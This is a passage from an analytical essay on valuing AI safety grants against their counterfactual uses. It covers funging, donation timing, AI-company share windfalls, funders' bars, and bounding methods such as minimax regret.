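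### What displaced money is worth

Subtraction works only if the analyst knows what the other funder would have done, and GiveWell mostly doesn't. When it adopted the method, it guessed that the government money its charities attract would otherwise have done about 75 percent as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, or somewhat under 100x in $CG. GiveWell said the figure roughly matched its intuitions and kept its estimates consistent, but it wasn't confident about what governments would have bought.

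In 2024, GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gave more specific estimates. It valued displaced government spending at about 5 percent of seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season. Since GiveWell rated that programme at around 30 times cash in Sokoto, Nigeria, displaced government money would be worth about 1.5 times cash, or double the earlier guess. GiveWell valued displaced money from the Global Fund, a large international health funder, at about 4.5 times cash, and from Gavi, which funds vaccines, at about 2 times cash. In $CG these are roughly 500x and 250x. The Global Fund estimate has some evidence behind it, because GiveWell looked at how the fund had reallocated unused money.

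The analyst also needs the chance that another funder would have stepped in. If d is that chance, or the share of the work that others would have paid for, and m_d is the value per dollar of what they do with the money they save, a grant to a programme worth m_s per dollar achieves:

**value per dollar = (1 − d) × m_s + d × m_d**

GiveWell estimated that, if it didn't fund the malaria programme, another large malaria funder would replace its money with a probability of 20 percent in Sokoto and 65 percent in Togo. It valued the money that funder would otherwise save at 14 percent of what the same money would achieve in the malaria programme. A grant therefore keeps about 83 percent of its apparent value in Sokoto and about 44 percent in Togo. GiveWell's final ratings were around 30 times cash for Sokoto and 11 for Togo. Without the adjustment for other funders, they would be about 36 and 25,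 so the adjustment explains much, but not all, of the gap between the two places.

A reader asked whether GiveWell chose these probabilities arbitrarily, and why it didn't use a range such as 50 to 70 percent. A staff member agreed that they were subjective guesses. GiveWell uses a single number because it has to decide whether to make the grant, but it also publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles of its estimates. With the reader's range for Togo, the grant would keep between 40 and 57 percent of its value. GiveWell has occasionally checked whether programmes it declined to fund got money elsewhere, and hopes to do this more often.

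The formula implies that funging can raise the value of an AI safety grant. It lowers the value only when the displaced money goes to something worse. Suppose $100 million of safety work is worth 320x, and there is a 40 percent chance that another funder would have paid for it. If that funder is a foundation that spends the money it saves on health grants at 1,000x, the $100 million grant achieves 592x, more than the safety work itself. If the foundation instead makes other safety grants that are 80 percent as good, the result is 294x. If the other funder is an AI company that spends the money on development worth 3x, the result is 193x.

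Small donors can displace money without knowing it. In GiveWell's example, someone gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full. GiveWell then gives the programme $50 less and puts that money towards malaria nets, the next item on its list. A small donation to a safety group that a large foundation planned to support could likewise end up paying for whatever that foundation funds next.

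### Would companies have done the safety work anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, since accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. Suppose a company cares only about these costs. It spends on safety until another dollar of safety work would earn no more than another dollar of development. If a foundation then supplies some of the same safety work for free, each further dollar the company spends on safety prevents fewer accidents, so the company moves money to development until the returns are equal again. The AI ends up as safe as before, and the foundation has in effect paid for faster development.

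*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a market in which this can happen. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers' questions. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training, and the number of accidents depends on the total amount of useful training data.

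In this model, data from outside add to the agencies' own data, so outside help replaces their own spending. If a charity gave every agency data equivalent to 1,000 of the agency's own training examples, each agency would buy 1,000 fewer. Further gifts would make the chatbots safer only after the agencies had stopped buying examples.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefits to its customers. That is a reason to want more safety spending, but outside money might not add to the total, because even a provider that spends too little can cut its own spending when somebody else offers to pay.

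The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, for which the replacement argument is much weaker. A company that might cause a global catastrophe would bear only a tiny part of the loss, so it has little commercial reason to prevent one. If the company would have spent nothing on a line of research, outside funding can't displace its spending. Independent testing is also hard to replace, because a company can't independently test its own product.

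Outside funding can even increase what companies spend. According to a UK government review, public support can draw in private research by sharing costs, building facilities or making discoveries that companies want to develop further. DSIT estimates that each £1 of public research spending attracts an average of £2 of private research spending, although that figure is not specific to AI safety. OpenAI has pledged money to a government fund, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, but this counts as extra safety spending only if OpenAI would not otherwise have spent the money on its own safety research.

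Published research could displace more spending than research for one company. If a $20 million grant produces a free method that lets five companies each cancel a $20 million project, it frees $100 million. Some of that may go to shareholders or customers, which is harmless, but companies in a race would probably spend much of it on development.

Fewer accidents could also reduce the pressure on companies and governments to take safety seriously. If a visible failure would have led to stricter rules, preventing it might leave the world less prepared for a worse one. This argument is more speculative because it depends on the failure being small enough to survive and on governments responding well.

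Analysts can avoid subtracting displaced work twice by following a rule from OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023), which the Trump administration revoked in 2025. If a subsidy replaces activity that would have happened anyway, the agency either records the lost activity as a cost or counts only the additional activity as a benefit. Suppose companies would have paid for $60 million of the $100 million in safety work. The funder gets credit for the other $40 million, plus or minus the effects of whatever the companies do with the $60 million they save.

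If the safety work is worth 320x and development 3x, the funder's $100 million achieves about 130x. If each $100 million of development brings dangerous AI forward by three hours, development is worth about −100x under the earlier illustration, and the result falls to about 70x. In that case, the safety budget would do net harm if companies would have paid for more than about three-quarters of the work. Nobody has measured that share, but it is probably high for training chatbots not to give bad legal advice and low for research on catastrophes whose damage no company expects to pay for.

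## Is keeping the money for later a better use?

A foundation that turns down a $100 million safety budget may invest the money instead of spending it elsewhere. Saving is then the counterfactual use, and its value depends on three things:

**value of a saved dollar = growth of the money × chance it is still useful × value per dollar when spent**

At 8.5 percent a year, roughly the historical return on large American companies' shares, $100 million becomes $150 million in five years. If safety work is worth 320x both now and in five years, waiting raises the benefit by half. But that gain would disappear if there were a one-in-three chance that advanced AI arrives first and makes the money useless, or if the value of safety work fell to about 210x because other funders had already paid for the best projects.

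*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an online essay for people who own shares in AI companies, predicts that the value of each dollar donated will fall quickly because far more money will go to AI safety within one or two years. It also argues that donations compound, as investments do, because early grants help organisations grow.

One commenter replied that donors will know more in a year, and gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for a donor's favourite project now is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. The donor may find something better by then, so $1.40 that can go to any project next year would be as good as $1.70 that must go to the current favourite. Waiting is then better if the money grows by more than 40 percent, rather than 70. Another commenter answered that people learn mostly from what funded projects do, so if all donors wait,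 they will not learn much.

How a donor saves can also limit what the money can fund later. A donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for future donations, can give only to tax-deductible charities, which are allowed to do only a little lobbying. A donor who later decides that lobbying is the best way to reduce AI risk can't take the money back to fund it.

### A model of when to spend on AI safety

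*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the research nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, models one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder divides the money among research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well but doesn't know when it will arrive.

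Research and influence both build up with spending, at diminishing rates. Doubling a year's research spending produces 23 percent more new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15 percent more influence. Research loses about 3 percent of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses half in under three years, because the companies that the funder has influence over may fall behind. The two combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder maximises the sum over all future years of:

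**chance AGI arrives that year × chance it goes well, given preparedness × discount factor**

The discount is 2 percent a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent later. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a series of actions over time, to solve for the whole spending path at once. On the best path, the last dollar adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it goes to research, influence or savings.

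The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. A range means that the figures in the text differ.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

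Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3 percent or less. If AGI arrives early, it is better to spend quickly, because the money has little time to grow. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve. The timing of spending also matters less in that case. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best spending schedule raises the chance of success by 39 percent when difficulty is medium and the median AGI arrival date is 2030, but by less than 2 percent when safety is hard and the median is 2050.

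These results depend on about 40 inputs that Cook chose, some in as little as five minutes. The $4 billion was about an eighth of the wealth Cook attributed to donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks after publication. The model recommends spending less if growth is slower, but still more than donors were spending.

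The model's estimate of what money achieves is also very optimistic. Adding $400 million, or 10 percent, to the starting sum raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7 to 33.2 percent. That is almost 0.4 percentage points per $100 million, ten times the effect implied by Sempere's median guess about the AI safety community.

A reviewer found an error in an optional part of the model, a "fire alarm" that signals AGI is close and prompts last-minute spending. The model calculates the effect of spending by raising the amount to a power, which can differ before and after the alarm. For example, if the power is 0.3 before and 0.5 after, $100 million measured in millions counts as 100 and produces about 4 units of research before the alarm and 10 after. Measured in billions, it counts as 0.1 and produces about 0.5 units before and 0.3 after. Whether it is better to wait for the alarm therefore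 depends on the unit of money used. Using the same power in both periods, with a multiplier for any difference in effectiveness, would fix this.

The spending rates in the table assume no fire alarm, so this error doesn't affect them, but it could affect the finding that an alarm raises the chance of success by 36 to 56 percent. The reviewer thought other mistakes also made the numbers unreliable, but considered the approach sound if one funder controls the whole budget. With several funders, each has to guess how the others will respond, and one who expects the others to spend early has more reason to save.

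### Why two funders lowered their bars in 2026

Global health funders face the same choice, and their funding bars reflect what they expect. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the bar rose to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because the organisation's assets had fallen. By December 2025 its largest funder's assets had grown by half, and Coefficient Giving lowered the bar slightly, to 2,000x. In July 2026 it cut the bar to 1,000x and raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

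The main reason was money that Coefficient Giving does not yet have. A funder makes its best grants first, so extra money goes to weaker ones. Suppose next year's funders will be rich enough to pay for everything above 1,000x. A dollar saved until then buys a grant worth about 1,000x. If grants worth 1,500x are still unfunded today, the funder should spend the dollar now, and keep spending until this year's bar (the value of the weakest grant it funds) is close to next year's. If the bar falls by half, that cancels eight and a half years of investment growth at 8.5 percent.

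Spending early also helps charities prepare to use larger sums. GiveDirectly, for example, pays its recipients by mobile phone and has raised investment to supply many more phones (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). GiveWell has grown from 38 to 85 researchers in two years (GiveWell, 2026). It granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell, 2026, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*). More researchers may find more good grants, which would slow the fall in the bar.

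GiveWell lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x earlier in the year. The two organisations' units differ, and Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. The conversion has three steps:

- GiveWell's 1x is worth a little over $CG 100 per dollar, if both organisations value health and income alike.
- Coefficient Giving gives health 25 percent more weight, and about 77 percent of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health. This adds 19 percent, for a total of about 125.
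- Coefficient Giving then multiplies by a "fudge factor" of 1.6, because its researchers tend to rate the same grant more highly than GiveWell's do. The result is about 200.

Coefficient Giving's own rounded figures, in which 9x equals about 2,000x, imply 222 instead of 200. Dividing 1,000 by 222 gives 4.5.

The fudge factor is the weakest step. When the two teams assessed a sample of each other's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times GiveWell's for its own grants, which include more long shots. The factor of 1.6 is a compromise that gives both teams' views equal weight. It measures a difference in scepticism, so it also matters for AI safety. With this factor included, GiveWell's 6x bar becomes about 1,300x, and the factor accounts for most of the gap between that figure and the 600x to 700x given earlier. An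 analyst who makes generous estimates of a safety grant's effect should compare them with the higher figure.

On this conversion, GiveWell's bar is still above Coefficient Giving's, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good. Coefficient Giving expects the $1 billion to bring the bars closer together. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or giving GiveWell more.

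### How much money may come from AI companies

Much of the expected money is in AI company shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to Pollard. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

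The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion in October, but *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) had put it at $220 billion in May. The lower figure may be out of date, since it implies OpenAI is worth only $500 billion.

These holdings total $320 billion to $410 billion, not counting gifts from Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Ransohoff estimated in May that the new fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly a tenth of these holdings each year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion.

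Most of this money may go to other causes. Anthropic says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company, and it has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund. But even a small share would matter, since donors gave only about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Three percent of $37 billion is about $1.1 billion, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

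The money could also shrink before anyone gives it away. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the listing price on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which added about $19 billion to the value of the founders' pledge. Five days after the listing, they were below the $83 listing price (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They then rose 11 percent in one day (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have to wait through these swings.

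A crash would probably hit several donors at once. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a proxy for AI investments in general. A coalition of OpenAI's critics wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify for this reason, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the volatile assets behind its plans, but its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved a stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025.

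### When money and need rise together

AI shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, and rapid progress would also change how much good a dollar of charity can do. Multiplying the average return on the shares by the average value of a future grant therefore gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. AI shares double in a boom and lose three-quarters of their value in a crash, for an average gain of 12.5 percent. Global health funders have more money in a boom, so their bar falls to 500x, and in a crash it rises to 2,000x. A dollar saved in AI shares is then worth 1,000x in a boom and 500x in a crash, or 750x on average. Multiplying the average return by the average bar would give about 1,400x, which is too high because the donor has the most money when it does the least good. A dollar kept in cash earns nothing but is worth the average bar of 1,250x.

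A boom could make AI safety spending more or less valuable. It may bring more danger, which would make safety work more valuable, or it may bring so much money that every good project already has funding. The table uses the same boom and crash, with invented values for safety work.

| Later use of the money | Value per dollar in a boom | Value per dollar in a crash | Saved in cash | Saved in AI shares |
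|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health grants | 500x | 2,000x | 1,250x | 750x |
| Safety work, if a boom mainly raises the need | 600x | 200x | 400x | 625x |
| Safety work, if a boom mainly brings more funding | 200x | 600x | 400x | 275x |

If a safety grant is worth 320x today, saving in AI shares is better in the second row and worse in the third. There is little evidence on which row is closer to the truth. Rapid progress leaves less time to train researchers or start organisations, however much money there is. But AI systems might do much of the research by then, and a late donation could then buy a lot of it quickly.

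The essay for shareholders recommends diversifying away from the leading AI companies. One commenter suggested that shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, might do just as well. Selling Anthropic shares to buy Nvidia's protects a donor if Anthropic fails, but not if AI shares fall together.

### What advanced AI does to ordinary charity

Waiting is riskier for global health donors, because advanced AI could remove the need for their money. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it expects that AI, if developed safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid.

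The career calculator's discount for this, which leaves a donation to GiveWell's charities at 74 percent of its usual value, is an average over three cases:

| Case | Probability | Share of usual value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% | less than 0.01% |
| AGI has not arrived | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |

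The 3.1 percent is two years of life gained out of a possible 58. The 10 percent, which allows for a delay before AI ends poverty, is made up. Raising it to 50 percent would lift the total to 86 percent. Correcting the calculator's mistaken 0.75 percent risk of catastrophe to 25 percent changes the total by only half a percentage point. The total depends most on the chance that AGI arrives, which comes from the misdated forecast. Doubling that chance would cut the total to about 48 percent.

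Cutting a donation's value to 10 percent makes sense if the donor gives after AI has ended poverty. But an end to poverty in 2035 would not help a child who would die of malaria next year, and saving that child may do more good than usual, because the child would go on to live a long and prosperous life. The risk of a catastrophe does reduce the value of giving today. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies in ten years lowers the expected benefit of saving a child by about 8 percent, because the child would gain only ten years instead of 51 if the catastrophe happened.

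The 74 percent is therefore a better estimate for money that a donor saves and gives to health charities later. The savings would have to grow by 35 percent to make up for the chance that AI has made them unnecessary. To break even with health grants made this year at 1,000x, the $100 million safety budget must reduce risk by 3.1 in a million. If the money would otherwise have been held in cash and spent on equally good grants later, the budget only has to reduce risk by 2.3 in a million.

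## How can the value of an unknown alternative be bounded?

If the funder of the $100 million safety budget kept no record of its other plans, nobody can say whether the money would otherwise have gone into savings, a tax cut or a health charity. An analyst can still compare the budget with a few uses whose value is easier to estimate, and calculate how much the spending must reduce extinction risk to match each one.

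### A ladder of reference uses

| What the $100 million might have paid for | Multiple | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption by people on $50,000 a year | 1x | 3.1 in a billion |
| Small cash gifts to people on $500 a year, under log utility | 100x | 3.1 in 10 million |
| GiveDirectly's cash transfers, including effects on neighbours and health | about 350x | 1.1 in a million |
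| Grants at Coefficient Giving's current funding bar | 1,000x | 3.1 in a million |

The thresholds still count only people alive today. GiveDirectly's programme does about as much good per dollar as the 320x budget, which lowers the risk by one in a million.

The two figures for cash differ because a real programme has delivery costs and side effects. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that about half of the benefit comes from the recipients' own consumption and a third goes to people in nearby villages. GiveWell rates the programme at 3.3 times its benchmark, with a middle range of 2.0 to 4.1, or very roughly 210x to 430x in $CG. A trial in Kenya found much larger gains for neighbours. Taken at face value, that result would raise the rating to 4–6 times the benchmark, and the 320x budget would then clearly do less good than cash.

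### What a higher η does to the ladder

The 100x figure for small cash gifts assumes log utility (η = 1). At η = 1.59, the same gifts are worth about 1,500x, which ranks them above health grants at the funding bar. That ranking is valid only if the analyst also reconsiders the monetary value assigned to a healthy year.

Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000x corresponds to a healthy year for every $100 spent. If people on $500 a year would give up two years' income, or $1,000, for a healthy year, they would value $100 of health spending ten times as highly as $100 in cash. Log utility gives the same ratio, with the health grant at 1,000x and the cash at 100x. If the analyst raises η to 1.59 but leaves the healthy year at $CG 100,000, the cash rates higher than the health grant, even though the recipients would choose the health grant.

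To respect their choice, the analyst has to value their healthy year at about $CG 1.5 million, which raises the health grant's value to 15,000x. Someone on $50,000 who would also give up two years' income for a healthy year still values it at $CG 100,000, whatever η is. The two groups' healthy years are worth the same only at η = 1.

With a higher η, the safety budget's multiple depends on how the analyst handles this gap:

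- Using $CG 1.5 million for everybody multiplies the value of safety work and health grants by 15. The thresholds for cash gifts and health grants then return to 3.1 in 10 million and 3.1 in a million, and only the threshold for consumption in rich countries falls, to about 2 in 10 billion.
- Using each group's own valuation favours health grants for the poor. If a tenth of the people whom the safety work protects live on $500 and the rest on $50,000, the 320x budget rises to about 770x, but the health grant rises to 15,000x. The safety work would then have to lower the risk by about 20 in a million to match it.

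More data may not settle how fast marginal utility falls with income (η). Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that no objective method determines this, so analysts have to choose the weights by judgement. It is therefore better to work out the ladder separately for each η than to combine the results into one wide range, because a reader who has settled on log utility doesn't need a range widened to include other people's preference for η = 2.

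### Bounds instead of a best guess

When m_a is unknown, the economist Charles Manski's advice in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) is to start with what the data and the most believable assumptions establish, even if that is only a range. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the evidence narrows it to a range but not to a single value. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further, but fewer people will believe the result. An analyst who simply picks a plausible figure for m_a gets an exact conclusion that rests on assumptions nobody can support, which Manski calls "incredible certitude".

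The range can be much wider than common sense suggests. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates this with the Perry Preschool experiment, in which 67 percent of the children in the programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49 percent of the control group. Suppose a town offers the same programme but lets parents decide. The graduation rate would be between 49 and 67 percent, as one would expect, if preschool never makes a child worse off or if parents choose at random. Without either assumption, it could be anywhere from 16 to 100 percent. The two rates add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of children would graduate with or without preschool. If all the other parents made the wrong choice, only those children would graduate.

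For the safety budget, the rule is simple once the analyst has a lower bound L and an upper bound U for the alternative:

- If m_s is above U, the safety budget was the better use.
- If m_s is below L, the alternative was better.
- If m_s lies between them, the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| What the analyst assumes about the money | Range for the alternative | Safety at 4x | Safety at 320x | Safety at 4,600x |
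|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limits | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| It would have done at least as much good as consumption at $50,000, and no more than grants at the bar | 1x to 1,000x | Unsettled | Unsettled | Better |
| A government would have cut taxes or funded hospitals, research or children's programmes | 1.25x to 10x | Unsettled | Better | Better |
| A foundation would have made health grants at the bar | 1,000x | Worse | Worse | Better |

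If a safety budget is valued at 320x, it is enough to know that a government paid for it, whether the ministry would otherwise have chosen hospitals or tax cuts. At 4x, we need to know much more about the alternative, because the budget does more good than a tax cut but less than the hospitals. If we assume that each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of a 1 percent risk, the value is 4,600x, and the safety budget does more good than every alternative in the table except the one in the first row.

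### Is the funding bar really an upper bound?

A funding bar describes the weakest grant that a funder will make, so it is an odd choice of upper bound on what money could achieve. It works as one only if losing the money would have made the funder drop its weakest grants, and if the funder would not have found anything better to fund.

GiveWell sets its bar to meet the first condition, but most of the programmes it funds are well above the bar, and a loss of $100 million would take money from some of them. GiveWell recently cut the bar from 8 to 6 times the benchmark. Losing that much would push it back to about 8, so the average lost grant would be worth about 7 times the benchmark. The gap between the bar and the value of the lost grants is much larger if the money was tied to one excellent project, for instance because the donor cared only about a particular vaccine.

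The bar is also an estimate. Open Philanthropy set it at roughly 1,000x in 2021, but wasn't confident that either this figure or the estimates it compared with the bar were right to within a factor of two. If the true value is between 500x and 2,000x, a safety budget has to lower the risk by between 1.6 and 6.2 in a million to match it. Open Philanthropy also thought it might find enough good projects in research and advocacy to raise the bar again.

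Open Philanthropy gave a reason to doubt that the alternative could have been ten times better than the bar at large scale. About 5 million children under five die each year. At the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants at the time, preventing all those deaths would have cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year. So if projects ten times as good could use more than $3 billion a year, they would have to do as much good as ending child mortality.

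But this barely limits the value of a single $100 million. At 10,000x, that sum would do as much good as saving about 196,000 young children, or 4 percent of the yearly deaths, which is not absurd. Estimates for individual grants can be similarly high. In a simplified example from Coefficient Giving, a $350,000 grant for a cheap device that detects lead in paint gains an expected 23,000 healthy years, a multiple of about 6,500x. However, spending the whole $100 million this well would take nearly 300 such projects. So 1,000x is a reasonable upper bound for a funder that would have spread the money over its usual health grants, but a poor one for a funder with an exceptional project ready to fund. The bound doesn't apply if the money would have gone to another safety project, because that project could be worth as much as the one under review.

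### Is the lower bound really above zero?

The lowest estimate assumes that the money would at least have paid for someone's ordinary consumption. If that person was a donor living on $500,000 a year, the value drops from 1x to 0.1x. This makes no practical difference to a budget at 320x.

The possibility that the alternative is harmful matters more. In the earlier illustration, $100 million of AI development brings dangerous AI forward by three hours, which gives that spending a value of about −100x. If the lower bound is −100x, a safety budget that achieves nothing might still be the better use of the money, because it keeps the money from something worse. In the preschool example, the range narrowed mainly because the programme was assumed never to harm a child, and assuming a harmless alternative would have the same effect here. That assumption is easy to accept for a tax cut or malaria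 nets, but whether an AI company's spending does harm is exactly what is in dispute.

Even a careful lower bound covers only the alternatives someone has thought of. Manski points out that decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and cannot account for possibilities missing from that list.

### Putting probabilities on the alternatives

Bounds ignore how likely each alternative was. Suppose the analyst thinks there was a 90 percent chance that the money would have gone to consumption at 1x, a 9 percent chance that it would have gone to cash gifts at 100x and a 1 percent chance that it would have gone to health grants at 1,000x. The expected value of the alternative is:

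**0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9x**

A safety budget matches the alternative's average value of 19.9x if it lowers the risk by about 6.2 in 100 million. Half of that average comes from the 1 percent chance that the money would go to health grants. Raising that chance to 3 percent, and lowering the chance that it would go to consumption by the same amount, doubles the average to 39.9x.

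The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the values, is the wrong average for comparing welfare. An analyst may still prefer it because the figures span three orders of magnitude, and its result of 1.6x is closer to what would probably have happened.

To see why, suppose there were 100 separate budgets of $100 million, each with these odds. Ninety of the alternatives would produce $CG 9 billion in total, nine would produce $CG 90 billion, and the last would produce $CG 100 billion. Together they would produce $CG 199 billion, or 19.9x the $10 billion spent. If all 100 budgets instead went to safety work at 4x, they would produce $CG 40 billion. That is about a fifth as much, even though each safety budget would have had a 90 percent chance of doing more good than its alternative.

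Geometric means suit quantities that multiply, such as the yearly growth of an investment, but welfare from different uses of money adds up. A 1 percent chance that the money would have achieved nothing also reduces the geometric mean to zero, and the mean has no sensible value if some outcomes are negative. Diminishing returns to income are no reason to use it either, because the multiples already include them through η.

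Coefficient Giving uses expected value in its decisions, so it treats a 10 percent chance of a 30,000x return as equivalent to a nearly certain 3,000x return. A comparison between a safety budget and the grants of a funder like this should use expected value for both.

Averaging ratios causes a related error. With safety at 4x, dividing by each possible alternative gives ratios of 4, 0.04 and 0.004, whose weighted average of 3.6 makes the safety budget look 3.6 times as good as its alternative. But dividing the other way round makes the alternative look 5 times as good as the safety budget on average, which contradicts the first result. Cases in which the alternative was nearly worthless and little was at stake dominate the first average. Subtracting the alternative's value from safety's before averaging avoids the problem and gives 4 − 19.9, a loss of 15.9x.

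All this depends on probabilities that the analyst has made up, so it often helps to calculate what probability would change the answer. If the alternative was either consumption at 1x or health grants at 1,000x, a safety budget at 320x has the higher expected value unless the chance of health grants was above 32 percent. An analyst may not know whether the chance that a finance ministry would have funded such grants was 0.1 or 2 percent, but can still be confident that it was below 32 percent.

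### Choosing by the worst regret

People who would rather not use probabilities when they have so little basis for them can use the minimax regret rule instead. The regret of a choice is the welfare lost by making it instead of the choice that turns out to be best. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Take the 320x budget, with an alternative worth anything from 1x to 1,000x:

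| Choice | Regret if the alternative is worth 1x | Regret if it is worth 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Spend all $100 million on safety | 0 | $CG 68 billion |
| Spend nothing on safety | $CG 31.9 billion | 0 |
| Spend $32 million on safety | $CG 21.7 billion | $CG 21.7 billion |

If the funder has to choose between all and nothing, the rule says not to fund the safety budget, because the worst regret from funding it is more than twice as large. If the funder can divide the money, the rule gives safety a share of:

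**(m_s − L) ÷ (U − L) = (320 − 1) ÷ (1,000 − 1) = 32 percent**

The other 68 percent stays where it would have gone anyway. This split makes the two regrets equal, so moving money in either direction would make one of them larger. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, derives the general result for a planner who doesn't know which of two medical treatments is better. Such a planner always gives each treatment to some patients.

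Manski describes an imaginary disease that kills everyone who doesn't get the right treatment. Only one of two treatments works, and nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. If each treatment is equally likely to work, both policies save half the population in expectation, but splitting protects against the worst outcome.

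*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that a planner who can't divide the budget minimizes maximum regret by picking whichever option would have received at least half of a divided one. For the safety budget, this means comparing m_s with the midpoint between L and U, here about 500x. Minimax regret doesn't require stating probabilities, but in this case it leads to the same decision as the rather strange assumption that L and U are equally likely and nothing in between is possible.

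The result is therefore sensitive to the upper bound. If U were Coefficient Giving's previous bar of 2,000x, the safety share would be 16 percent. If U were 500x, the share would be 64 percent, and the all-or-nothing rule would favour safety. The safety share doubled when the bar fell from 2,000x to 1,000x, although nobody had learned anything about what this funder would otherwise have done with the money.

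Manski also gives a version for planners who care about the logarithm of total welfare, and so about proportional losses. It would raise the safety share from 32 to 59 percent, because ending up with 1x instead of 320x is a larger proportional loss than ending up with 320x instead of 1,000x. This version would make sense only if the $100 million produced most of the world's welfare. The welfare at stake here is so small relative to the world's total that the logarithm is almost linear, which returns the share to 32 percent.

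### When the value of safety work is uncertain too

The analysis so far has treated m_s as a known number, but in practice it is never known. Minimax regret can handle a range of values on both sides of the comparison. Climate economists face a comparable problem, because several dozen groups run climate models and nobody can show which model is best. Manski describes work with two colleagues that treats every credible model as possibly right and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

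If we do the same with the published estimates of what safety work achieves, letting m_s range from 4x to 4,600x, the safety share rises from 32 to 82 percent. Including Sempere's 120,000x brings it to 99 percent. Greater uncertainty about safety work increases spending on it, because the rule responds to the most optimistic estimate, however weak its basis. An opponent could reverse the result by adding an equally speculative estimate of harm.

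The maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, is just as fragile. If m_s is known to be 320x, maximin puts all the money into safety, since the alternative might be worth only 1x. If the safety work could instead do harm, at −230x as in the earlier example, maximin puts all the money into the alternative.

| Method, for an alternative between 1x and 1,000x | Safety at 4x | Safety at 320x | Safety at 4,600x |
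|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Unsettled | Unsettled | Fund safety |
| Expected value, with the 90, 9 and 1 percent odds | Choose the alternative | Fund safety | Fund safety |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Choose the alternative | Choose the alternative | Fund safety |
| Minimax regret, divisible budget | 0.3 percent to safety | 32 percent to safety | Fund safety |
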